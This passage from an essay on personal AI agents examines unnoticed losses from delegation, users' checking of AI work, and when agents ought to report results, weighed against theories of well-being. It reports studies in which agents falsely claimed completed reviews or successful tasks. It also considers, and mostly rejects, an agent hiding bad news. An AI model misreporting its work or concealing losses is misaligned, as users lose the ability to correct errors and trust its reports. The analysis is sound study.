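| Preserved capacities | Users keep opportunities to understand, supervise and judge | Doubtful: nothing prompts her to look |

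Oversight and contestability depend on what Maria is able to do, so a log can satisfy the condition for oversight even if she never reads it. Contesting a result is harder, because she has to learn of it in time. If the internet company lets customers withdraw from a new contract within 30 days, that period could end before Maria learns that the contract exists. She might also struggle to get the photographs back if the agent had agreed to give them away permanently.

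For the last condition, Mateescu suggests looking for periodic reviews and active confirmations, neither of which Maria's agent provides. Approvals through ChatGPT Wallet would involve her in paying the electricity bill again, although a quick face scan gives her little practice in judging whether the amount is right. Mateescu contrasts current agents with Calendar.help, an earlier system that arranged meetings by email. Its users could see what it was doing and interacted with it often, so they stayed more involved in the work.

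These are conditions for delegation to be legitimate, not for it to benefit the user. Maria's arrangement could fail the last one and still improve her life, and an agent could meet all five while doing nothing useful. But for someone who considers autonomy a good, each failure is a possible loss to weigh against the $306.

### How disuse could weaken supervision

When Maria paid the electricity bill herself, she saw the amount every month and knew that $90 was normal. After five years of letting an agent pay it without looking, she might not know whether $140 was a mistake, a price rise or a sign that her boiler was failing. She might also have forgotten her password and how to read the bill, in which case she could check the agent's work only by asking the agent.

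Some of what she would lose is information rather than skill, and she could regain it by spending an hour with some recent bills. Her judgment about when to trust a company's explanation may take longer to recover. She never haggled over internet plans, so she has no skill at that to lose. But a 19-year-old who has used an agent since moving into a first flat may never learn to read a contract. An agent that handled every easy case and passed on only the hard ones would make the problem worse, because the user would face the hard cases without any practice.

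Years of using a background agent may weaken people's ability to supervise it in this way, but this is conjecture. Copilot Actions is a Microsoft system that carries out tasks such as booking restaurants in the background, and Mateescu calls the long-term effects of relying on it an open question. Mateescu also cites a 2025 survey of 666 people by Gerlich, which found that people who used AI tools more often tended to hand over more of their thinking and to have weaker critical thinking. Mateescu acknowledges that the survey didn't study delegation to agents. The association may also partly reflect which people choose to use AI often.

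*AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) reports a Microsoft study's warning that judgment and critical thinking could be left "atrophied and unprepared". Maria's situation is also somewhat different, because checking an electricity bill depends more on familiarity with past bills than on critical thinking.

If the conjecture is right, Maria could prevent some of the loss by paying the bill herself every January, which would take five minutes and remind her what electricity costs. But she would first have to suspect that she was losing something, and she has little reason to while the agent makes no mistakes.

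## Losses that users do not notice

Maria's agent could log five completed tasks in a year in which some of them had gone worse for her than they should have. (Agents sometimes also claim success on tasks they never finished, but suppose hers did everything it recorded.)

A user who sees only that a task was completed may miss three kinds of problem. The agent may have done the task badly, for instance by accepting $58 a month for the internet plan when a better negotiator would have got $50. It may have followed an instruction without doing what the user wanted, for instance by cancelling a newspaper that Maria never reads but wants to keep paying for. Even a task done well may change the user's behaviour for the worse, for instance if Maria uses more electricity because she no longer sees the bill.

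How much a fault harms a user depends on the comparison. At $58 a month instead of $50, Maria pays $96 more over the year than she would with a better agent, but $144 less than with no agent. The agent has still benefited her, though less than it could have. Losing the newspaper or using more electricity can leave her worse off than if she had no agent.

### Agents that strike worse bargains

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office volunteered to trade their belongings through AI agents based on its Claude model. Each agent had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval.

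Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people later brought in the goods and exchanged them.

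In the two mixed markets, participants completed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus, the stronger model, represented them than when Haiku did. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are not trivial given the median price of $12, although Anthropic notes that they may be overestimates if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

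In one case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The seller received $27 less with Haiku, and the buyer saved that amount. A weaker agent can therefore shift money from one person to the other without making the two worse off overall.

Participants couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to negotiate hard. Such instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether participants' items sold or on what they paid as buyers. Sellers who gave them did get about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

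Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all of them. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 when Opus had made the deal and 4.06 when Haiku had. Participants were slightly more satisfied with the Opus deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus once and Haiku once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

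Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence for the disadvantage is stronger than the evidence that people couldn't notice it. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. Fairness ratings are also imprecise, because most people would call both $12 and $14.50 a fair price for a used lamp.

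Even so, these participants had much better information than most users get. They could compare four sets of results, while someone who sells a bike through an agent ordinarily learns of one price at most. A seller who receives $38 has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65. Users can therefore see a result and still miss a loss, because the loss is the difference between that result and one that never happened.

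The experiment was also limited because its participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues for small stakes. Anthropic sells both models and stands to gain if customers decide they need the stronger one. It did not run a market without agents, so the experiment can't show whether Haiku's users did worse than they would have on their own. Many would probably not have tried to sell their goods at all.

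The price differences would matter more if they carried over to larger sums. Haiku's extra $2.45 per purchase was about 12% of the average price of $20.05. A user whose agent overpaid by the same proportion on $2,000 of purchases a year would lose about $244, slightly more than the price of a year of ChatGPT Plus. Nobody has shown that the proportion would hold, and shops with fixed prices leave little to negotiate. But the loss could also be larger, because Anthropic didn't make its market especially adversarial, and a company's sales agent might exploit a weak negotiator more thoroughly than a colleague's agent did.

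When one participant arrived at the exchange, he found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste extremely well, but he presumably had little use for a second board. Anthropic observes that a human probably wouldn't have bought the duplicate.

He found out about the snowboard because he had to collect it. If an agent had bought him a second travel insurance policy with the same cover as his first, he might have paid for both for years.

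### Paying without looking

Long before AI agents, automatic bill payment removed many people's reasons to look at their bills. Sexton (2015), in *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects*, found that enrolling in it increased electricity use by 4.0% among households and by as much as 8.1% among businesses. He attributes the increase to people who don't inspect their bills and come to think electricity is cheaper than it is.

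The data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, and covered 1994 to 2010. Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) describes how Sexton compared changes in use over time between customers who had started paying automatically and customers who hadn't. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as a preference for large houses. It may not remove the effect of changes that happen around the time of enrolment, for instance if people who have just had a baby both sign up for automatic payment and turn up the heating.

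If the 4% applied to Maria, her electricity would cost $43.20 more a year, while the agent saves her only $30 in late fees. Having the agent pay the bill would then leave her $13.20 worse off, and her total saving from the five tasks would fall from $306 to $262.80.

She would get something for the $43.20, such as a warmer bathroom in January, so she loses only the part of the price that exceeds what the extra electricity was worth to her. That loss could be quite small. Utilities also offer budget billing, which spreads the cost of expensive seasons evenly over the year. Low-income customers who joined such a programme used 6.7% more electricity, and for them a higher bill could mean going without something they needed more.

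Unlike an automatic bank transfer, an agent can read the bill. It could compare Maria's use with the same month last year and notice an increase. But the increase would average only $3.60 a month, and a cold week could easily hide it, so the agent would have to allow for the weather or wait for a full year of bills. Unless Maria had connected it to her thermostat, it also couldn't turn down the heating, and any saving would depend on getting her attention. Sexton suggested that utilities could require customers to open an email or text message at least monthly before the payment goes through, which is close to ChatGPT Wallet's approval step.

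Automatic credit card payments can prevent one kind of loss while causing a larger one. In *Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments*, Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues (2021) used a random sample of 10% of British cardholders in 2013 and 2014 to study people who set up automatic payment of the monthly minimum, which is usually the interest and fees plus 1% of the balance. After the switch, the share of monthly payments they missed fell from about 12% to 1%.

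But people also stopped making the larger payments they used to make by hand, although they still could. The researchers matched 3,311 cards that switched with similar cards that didn't, and followed both for six months before and after. Switching reduced payments by about 40%, or £148 on average. People might have switched because they already intended to pay less, so the researchers also estimated the effect using how common switching was in the cardholder's neighbourhood, and got a reduction of 55%.

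An agent that pays only the minimum on a credit card each month can cost the user more than it saves. In an invented example, Sam owes £1,200 on a card at 1.5% interest a month and buys nothing more with it. Paying by hand, he pays £200 a month but forgets the third payment and is charged a £12 late fee. He clears the debt in eight months and pays about £94 in interest and fees. If an agent pays the minimum every month instead, he avoids late fees, but after a year he has paid about £205 in interest and still owes £1,064.

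In simulations by Sakaguchi and colleagues, credit cards with automatic minimum payments would have incurred 19.8% less in interest and fees if their holders had never switched to those payments. The difference is about 8.4% of all interest and fees in the British credit card market. The researchers suspect that people stopped paying attention to their balances, but acknowledge having no direct evidence of this.

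An agent told to make sure that Sam never gets a late fee could satisfy the instruction by paying only the minimum. The problem is the amount rather than the automation, because automatically paying the full balance would have avoided both the fee and the interest. An agent that can see Sam's current account, unlike a fixed payment order, could pay the full balance whenever this would leave him with at least £500. Sam would have to set that limit, since only he knows how much cash he needs to feel safe.

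Such an agent might do better than a reminder. In an online experiment by the same team, 106 people chose to pay little or nothing above the minimum on an imaginary bill, and 78 of them raised the amount after seeing what they would have to pay to clear the debt in one, two or three years. Real cardholders may be harder to persuade. Chicago Booth reports that Benedict Guttman-Kenney, one of the researchers, thinks regulators face a difficult choice between restricting consumers' options and doing nothing if nudges don't work. An agent with permission to pay more could make the larger payment without having to persuade Sam each month.

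### Forgotten subscriptions

Maria's agent saved her $132 by cancelling her forgotten subscription, assuming she would otherwise have paid for it all year. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) provides evidence on how long people keep subscriptions they no longer value.

A study of ten popular subscription services used records from a large American payment card network. When a card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give each service the new card's details, so keeping a subscription requires a decision. In most months, about 2% of a service's original subscribers dropped out, but about 8% did in each of the two months around a card replacement. Many of these people had presumably stopped wanting the service earlier but hadn't cancelled it.

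The researchers then built a model in which subscribers consider whether to continue only in some months. On average across the ten services, a subscriber had an 18% chance of doing so in a given month. Inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87% compared with what they would have earned if the same subscribers had reconsidered every month. The increase ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another.

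If Maria had an 18% chance of reconsidering each month, she would have had only an 11% chance (0.82¹¹) of paying all 11 charges that the agent spared her. On average she would have paid about four, so the agent's expected saving would be roughly $49. She might have paid more than four, because a subscription someone has completely forgotten is harder to reconsider than one they merely use less.

Einav and colleagues can't tell how much of the delay comes from forgetting and how much from the effort of cancelling. A second model, in which everyone pays attention but cancelling is a nuisance, fits the data nearly as well and implies a larger effect on revenue, 120% on average. They think inattention is probably the more important cause. The distinction matters less for an agent that can cancel than for regulators, because the agent can both remember the subscription and go through the steps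 to cancel it.

People who had used their cards for cash advances, an expensive way to borrow, dropped out more often when their cards were replaced. The researchers take this as a sign of low financial sophistication. If they are right, the people who would gain most from an agent that cancels things may also be among those least able to check whether it cancelled the right ones.

A helpful agent could also make the problem worse. If Maria's card expired and the agent entered the new details everywhere, it would save her an evening of typing but remove the occasion when many people notice what they are paying for. Requiring an active choice every six months would have reduced the services' extra revenue from inattention by 45%, according to the model. An agent could apply a similar rule by checking twice a year which subscriptions Maria uses, though it would still have to find out about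 cases like the newspaper.

The agent may itself be a subscription. If Maria pays $20 a month for it and never looks at what it does, she has little basis for deciding whether to keep it. If it saved her $100 over a year, she would lose $140 even if it did every task correctly.

### Checking and still missing the fault

Users could try to protect themselves by checking their agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without carefully evaluating it. Some had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't been paying attention. One participant became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

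The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks each with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it contained an error but still passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. Before submitting the code, participants could read it, test it and question the agent.

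Participants failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who knew more about programming fixed more of the errors, but those with more experience with AI agents did no better than the rest.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might show nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the error but didn't realise what it meant.

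Seeing an error made participants more likely to fix a hidden one, though perhaps only briefly. When a hidden error came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence. But if the pattern holds, an agent that rarely fails visibly would give its user little reason to look closely, and each success would make the next hidden error easier to miss.

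After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had done. In the second half of the experiment, participants fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%, although their confidence hardly changed. The researchers caution that practice or easier tasks may explain some of the improvement.

Errors are easier to miss in a computer program than in a household bill, so the share of errors that participants missed can't be applied directly to Maria. That share also ranged from 25% for the refunds task to 92% for the hardest. But the general problem still applies to her. Maria could read in the log that the agent had paid the electricity company $90 on 3 March and feel sure that everything was fine, without knowing whether the meter reading was right. Unlike her, the participants knew that they were supposed to check.

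### Losing money without feeling it

Whether an unnoticed loss makes someone's life go worse depends partly on what "unnoticed" means. Suppose Nadia used to spend an hour each year comparing car insurance. This year she leaves it to an agent, which renews her policy for $600, although she would have found the same cover for $540. She assumes $600 is a good price and never learns otherwise.

If having $60 less leads a user to skip a concert she would have enjoyed, even a hedonist will say the agent harmed her. Sam will also eventually feel the effect of owing £1,064, even if he blames grocery prices.

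The case is harder if Nadia would have left the $60 in her account for the rest of her life without thinking about it. According to hedonism, the money then makes no difference to her well-being, and if comparing insurers bores her, the agent has even made her life slightly better by sparing her that hour, despite overpaying.

On a desire theory, the loss doesn't directly harm Nadia if she wanted the money only for what it could buy. But some people hate overpaying as such. Suppose Nadia has a desire of strength 3 to pay no more than she has to, for its own sake. Without the agent, she would have paid $540 and known it was a good price. The table shows how overpaying affects her well-being on each view. It leaves out the boring hour and any desire to know, and again treats Forrester's conditions as enough for a benefit.

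| View | With the agent | Without the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, if her experiences are otherwise the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple desire theory | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| Believed satisfaction (Heathwood) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Awareness (Forrester) | 0 | 3 | −3 |

On Heathwood's view, overpaying does not harm Nadia as long as she believes she got a good price. Likewise, if the participants in Project Deal cared about getting fair deals and thought the Haiku deals as fair as the Opus ones, they benefited equally from both in this respect, whatever the prices were. The view is hard to accept because it makes an agent's skill at bargaining no more valuable to Nadia than its skill at reassuring her. A defender can reply that she will usually feel the loss of the money elsewhere in her life, and that this does count as a harm on Heathwood's view.

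Objective-list theories don't usually count money as good in itself, so losing the $60 would harm Nadia only through its effects. Her false belief about the price may count as a loss of knowledge, though it is probably too trivial to matter on theories that value only important knowledge. Sam's ignorance is more serious if he thinks he has nearly paid off his card, because he might take out a car loan he would have refused if he had known how much he still owed.

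Philosophers often use cases of betrayal to argue that people can be harmed without knowing it, such as the businessman whose family secretly despises him. A clumsy negotiation isn't much like that, since nobody has deceived Nadia or treated her with contempt. The case would be closer if the company behind her agent had secretly switched her to a weaker model while still charging her for the stronger one. She would then have a legitimate complaint even if the extra $60 never affected her life, and a hedonist could agree that the company had wronged her.

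## What a report is worth and what each theory recommends

Sam's agent could have prevented most of his loss with one message. If it had told him after the first month that it was paying only the minimum on his credit card, he could have gone back to paying £200 a month and cleared the debt within the year.

A report is any message in which an agent tells the user what it did, found or failed to do. Reports let users correct errors, and they can also inform later choices. Nadia can't get back the $60 she overpaid for car insurance, but if she knew she had overpaid, she might compare insurers herself next year. Reports can also let users know about successes, as when Maria learns that the archive has her mother's photographs. They can help users stay in control, for example by warning someone who rarely goes to the gym that the agent will cancel her membership on Friday unless she objects.

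These uses call for different messages. Maria needs to know the price, the terms and the deadline to cancel a bad contract, but she needs only one sentence that mentions her mother's photographs to enjoy the archive's decision.

Reports also take time to read, interrupt people and sometimes worry them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured a similar burden for the questions agents ask during a task. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. Human judges compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they agreed with the measure 75% of the time. A long report about something the user already knows probably takes more attention than a short one with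 news in it, though the paper studied questions rather than reports.

Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than reading the report that caused it, though someone folding laundry loses almost no time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) cites research finding that programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to recover if they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes if they were working on a system's architecture or security.

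### A simple model

The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. An agent should send a report when

p × r × L + v > c

Here p is the chance that the result is wrong or unwanted, L is what the user loses if it stays that way, and r is the chance that the user reads the report and can fix the problem. The report's other value is v, and its cost is c. L, v and c are in dollars as a stand-in for well-being, which is reasonable for bills but less so for photographs.

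Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the agent gets a $90 electricity payment wrong, and a 50% chance that Maria would read a report and could fix the problem. If the report has no other value, it is worth 0.005 × 0.5 × $90, or about $0.23. Reading it takes a minute, which costs $0.33 at $20 an hour, so a separate report on the payment isn't worth sending.

Now suppose the agent signs a new internet contract. There is a 10% chance that the terms don't suit Maria, and a bad contract would cost her $200. With the same r, the report is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $200, or $10, which is thirty times the cost of reading it.

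A report on the electricity payment would become worthwhile if the chance of an error rose from 0.5% to just over 0.7%. The result for the contract is much less sensitive to the estimated chance of a problem. The agent should report the contract unless that chance is below about 0.3%.

It is easy to overestimate r, because users may miss a message or fail to understand it. In interviews described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), one user often missed the moment an agent finished, despite watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, couldn't evaluate the agent's work and said, "I basically trust it."

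Even a careful reader can't correct an error that the report conceals. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report.

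*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes tasks in personal apps, which are closer to Maria's bill payment than reviewing files is. When the types of agent that explicitly signal completion failed these tasks, they falsely claimed success 75.8% of the time. If the same rate applied to failed electricity payments and Maria relied on the agent's word, r would fall from 0.5 to about 0.12, and the report would be worth $0.05. A confirmation from the electricity company would be better evidence.

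The value of r also depends on whether anything can still be done. If the agent has given the photographs away permanently, r is zero however carefully Maria reads the news. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she would rather keep them and that, if so, losing them would be as bad for her as losing $500. If the agent messages her a week before the gift and there is a 60% chance that she reads the message in time, the message is worth $30 (10% × 60% × $500). The same message a day after the gift can't prevent any of the loss. Agents should therefore tell users about irreversible acts beforehand.

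### Earlier work on the cost of interruption

Researchers at Microsoft worked on a similar problem with email. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) proposes that a computer should alert someone to a message when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected cost of interrupting them. The paper measures that value against what the user would have done anyway. Most people check their email from time to time, so an alert only lets them see a message sooner.

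Suppose an agent mistakenly signs a user up for a service that costs $1 a day until someone cancels it. If the user reads the log every Sunday, an alert on Wednesday saves $4. Maria never reads the log, so an alert could save her much more if she reads alerts.

In the simple model, L should therefore exclude any loss the user would have avoided without the report. If an electricity payment failed, the company would send Maria a reminder, and she would probably pay a $15 late fee rather than lose $90. This reduces the report's value from $0.23 to $0.04 and makes the case against sending it much stronger.

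The cost of an alert depends on what the user is doing. Horvitz and colleagues describe how a system could estimate this from the user's calendar, office sounds and computer activity. *Learning and Reasoning About Interruption* describes ways to learn the costs from data. At $20 an hour, interrupting a programmer during architecture work could cost $10 to $20, at least as much as the report on the internet contract is worth. If the agent waits until the evening, reading the report takes a minute and the programmer can still cancel.

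People often prefer to wait for an agent's help. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 people familiar with AI agents to judge imagined situations. In one comparison, the agent could either help at once, with the user spending ten minutes reviewing the work, or do the work while the user was inactive and present it later. About 64% of responses favoured waiting, even though immediate help wouldn't have delayed anything else.

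An agent can also ask before it acts. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. It did nothing when the probability was low, opened the calendar when it was high, and asked the user when it was in between.

The same method applies to Maria's vague instruction to cancel whatever she does not use. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that she wants to cancel the newspaper. Cancelling it would be worth $100 to her if she does and cost her $100 if she doesn't, and asking her costs $2. Cancelling without asking is worth $20 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. Asking is worth $58 on average if she answers. The agent should cancel without asking only if it is more than 98% sure.

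Bui and Evangelopoulos apply this reasoning to programming agents, which they think should choose between notifying, asking, drafting something and staying silent. In public material about five such agents, they found no description of an agent meaningfully calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or treating silence as a deliberate choice.

### Too many reports, and digests

A report that seems worth sending on its own can still make other reports less useful. Suppose Maria reads ten reports a month, picked at random, and can fix half of the problems she reads about. If the agent sends ten, r is 0.5 and the report on the internet contract is worth $10. If it sends another thirty about routine payments, she reads only a quarter of the forty, and r falls to 0.125 for every report.

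Maria spends the same ten minutes reading, but the contract report is now worth $2.50, which is $7.50 less than before. The thirty new reports are worth $1.69 together, even if each failed payment would cost her the full $90.

The fixed limit of ten is an assumption. A user who can recognise important reports from their subject lines would lose less, while one who gets annoyed and stops reading would lose more.

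Questions from agents can also compete for a user's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person, who can answer only one question at a time. They proved that no rule that considers each task separately always gives the best result, because answering one question delays the others. In simulations with three or four tasks at once, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules. An unread report may get less attention than a waiting question, because no task is on hold until the user reads it.

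Limits on messages can work well. In simulated customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues allowed agents only one to three questions per task. This cut the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents still scored 86% to 94% as high as they did with unlimited questions. But a limit on one agent doesn't limit the others. *Jagarin* (2026), a proposal for personal agents on phones, points out that if twenty institutions each have their own agent, each one decides independently when to interrupt the user.

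A digest spreads one interruption over many results. Horvitz and colleagues extend their rule to this case:

net value = sum of the values of the n messages − cost of one alert containing n messages

Suppose opening a digest takes a minute and reading each line takes five seconds. Reading about ten routine payments in one digest then costs $0.61, compared with $3.33 for ten separate reports. If each failed payment would cost Maria $90, the ten lines are worth $2.25 and the digest is worthwhile. If it would cost her only $15, they are worth $0.38, and the digest is worthwhile only if it also contains something more useful. Horvitz and colleagues add that summing the values of several messages can overestimate their total worth when they concern the same thing.

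Digests are unsuitable for news with a deadline. Suppose Maria has 14 days to cancel the internet contract, and the agent could have signed it on any day of the month. A monthly digest has only a 47% chance of arriving in time, so the expected value of the news falls from $10 to $4.67. That loss outweighs the minute saved. In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly note that grouping agents' requests for help reduces interruptions but risks delaying urgent decisions.

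### Experience theories: pleasure and worry

The theories of well-being differ mainly over what to include in v. For a hedonist, v is the pleasure a report brings, and c includes any worry or disappointment it causes. On this view, Maria's agent has a good reason to tell her about the archive. The acceptance gave her no pleasure while she didn't know of it, but the news could make her happy that evening and give her a reason to call her aunt.

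However, if the agent considers each message separately, it seems to have reason to report good news and keep quiet about losses. Suppose the archive refuses the photographs and nothing can be done. Telling Maria would only sadden her, and she would be most pleased to hear, falsely, that the archive had accepted them.

The best reply is that a hedonist should compare reporting policies, not single messages. If Maria knows that her agent reports only good news, she can infer from its silence that the archive refused, so the policy spares her feelings only as long as she doesn't understand it. She could also discover the refusal by accident and stop believing the agent's good news. Suppose hiding a loss spares her $5 worth of distress, but there is a 10% chance that she finds out and loses trust in the agent, which would cost her $100. The expected cost of hiding the loss is then $10, which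 is more than the $5 of distress it spares her.

The agent may also be wrong that nothing can be done. Maria might think of the county library, or know someone at the archive.

This reply works for most losses but not all. If the chance of discovery were 1%, hiding the refusal would cost her only $1 on average. A hedonist would then have to accept that silence was better for Maria, though they could still say her agent owed her the truth.

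### Simple desire theories: reports as a means

On the simple desire theory, the archive's acceptance benefits Maria just as much if she never hears of it, so v is usually zero. Reports matter because they let her correct failures and change her instructions. A short message in May asking whether she still wanted to give the photographs away would have taken her a minute to answer. Her answer could have stopped the agent from finishing a task she no longer cared about, or from giving away something she had decided to keep.

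In Yu's version of the theory, v also includes the desire to know, so hearing the archive's decision is worth 6 to Maria even if the news is bad. Yu, unlike the hedonist, therefore has a direct reason to report a hopeless refusal. If Maria doesn't care to know about the March electricity payment, a report on it has no such value.

### Awareness theories: timely news of success

Forrester thinks a satisfied desire doesn't benefit people until they are aware that it has been satisfied, so news of success has large direct value. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* treats knowledge as something that allows other things to benefit people, not as good in itself. News of a failure therefore has no direct value on his view, and the agent should report failures only for the effects of reporting them. News of success also has to arrive while the user still cares, so a late digest can be worthless.

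A strict version of this rule could flood the user with messages, because people have many satisfied desires they don't know about and an agent could report every one. If only conscious awareness counts, the agent would even have a reason to remind Maria about the archive every morning.

Forrester could answer that reports make people aware of something only if they read them. If Maria reads ten out of forty, she misses most of the good news too. Under the rule, news also has direct value only if it concerns something she wants for its own sake, which excludes most bills.

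She may not need a message for each success either. Suppose she expects the archive to decide by the end of June, and the agent has promised to tell her if it refuses. If the chance of refusal is 30% and the agent reports 90% of refusals, hearing nothing by July should raise her confidence in an acceptance from 70% to about 96%.

Her belief would also be better connected to the facts than ordinary trust in the agent, because she would probably have heard if the archive had refused. This brings it closer to the knowledge Forrester requires. But silence is good evidence only if the agent notices and admits its failures, which many agents in the file-review study did not do.

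The daily reminders are harder to rule out. If Forrester counts knowledge that Maria can bring to mind, one message is enough. Otherwise, he has to argue that rereading the same news every day is a burden to her.

### Objective-list theories: understanding and control

Objective-list theories can include understanding and control in v. A yearly overview could bring Maria's understanding of her affairs up to date without the agent having to report every payment. If the overview took twenty minutes to read, it would cost her about $6.67. It would also provide the periodic review that Mateescu recommends.

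A user needs more than information to have control. An agent that reports cancelling her gym membership has already made the decision, whereas one that gives her a week's notice and its reasons lets her decide for herself.

This rule could be tiresome, because knowledge is good for people on these theories even if they don't want it. Someone who hates paperwork might get long explanations for their own good. An objective-list theorist can reply that autonomy is also on the list, and that it includes choosing what to read. Besides, a user who skims the explanations won't learn much from them.

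### Where the rules agree and where they differ

The table shows what each kind of theory recommends for Maria, assuming that she would be pleased by good news and that she wants the archive to have the photographs for its own sake.

| Result | Experience | Simple desire | Awareness | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad contract she can still cancel | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once | Report at once |
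| A permanent gift of the photographs | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |
| A departure from her instructions | Ask first, or report at once | Ask first, or report at once | Ask first, or report at once | Ask first, or report at once |
| A routine bill, paid on time | No separate report | No separate report | No separate report | Include in an overview |
| The archive accepts | Report | Report if she wants to know | Report soon | Report |
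| The archive refuses, and nothing can be done | Perhaps stay silent | Report if she wants to know | No direct reason to report | Report |

The rules all recommend a report when it could prevent a large loss. The news about the internet contract is worth $9.67 more than it costs to read, so a theory could recommend silence only if the report did at least that much harm in some other way. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Raju et al., 2026) also mentions stakes and reversibility among the things an agent should consider before taking the initiative.

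An agent should report a departure from its instructions even if the result seems good, because the user may have had reasons the agent doesn't know about. Oh and colleagues asked participants to imagine telling an agent always to get confirmation before adding study sessions to a calendar. On one day the agent asked, and on another it added a session without asking and then said so. The session was correct and didn't clash with anything.

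Across such cases, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 points when an agent did the opposite. A report afterwards evidently didn't make up for not asking. But the study doesn't show that the agents shouldn't have reported what they did, since a user who trusts an agent less after such a report can restrict its permissions.

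The rules differ when little is left to correct, because the decision then depends on v. Once the archive has accepted the photographs, the case for telling Maria depends on whether she would enjoy the news, wants to know, or needs to know in order to benefit. The agent can't work this out from a dollar amount, but it could ask her in January whether she wants to hear how things turn out. Her answer wouldn't settle the dispute between the theories, but someone who says yes will usually enjoy good news as well as want it.

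### Users who ask not to be told

Henry told his agent never to mention his late wife's clothes again. On Yu's view, his desire not to know has a strength of 2, which makes v −4. A hedonist would also favour silence if hearing about the clothes would hurt Henry, and Forrester can accept silence for the same reason. On an objective list theory, silence means that Henry loses some knowledge but keeps control over what he hears.

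Henry's request makes v negative but doesn't remove the possible loss, L. Suppose the charity tells the agent that it has found his wife's ring in a coat pocket and will keep it until Friday. Henry almost certainly wasn't thinking of this when he gave the instruction, and he would probably be horrified to learn that the agent had said nothing. Yet a message about the ring would break the instruction as he worded it.

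The agent could avoid much of this difficulty by asking him at the start what he would still want to hear about. He might choose only valuables and legal problems. He could also have such news sent to his sister, who could collect the ring without his having to think about the clothes.

If Henry had considered a case like the ring and still wanted silence, the agent should probably obey. He bears most of the loss himself, and he could never get the silence he wants from an agent that overrides clear refusals. The argument is weaker if other people would suffer, for example if he didn't want to hear about missed rent on a flat he shares with his children.

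Henry may also change his mind. In two years he might like to know who wears the blue coat, but the agent can't ask him without mentioning the clothes. It can keep a record for him to open if he wishes, which won't affect him until he does. Jin and colleagues similarly propose that users should be able to check on a task whenever they choose.

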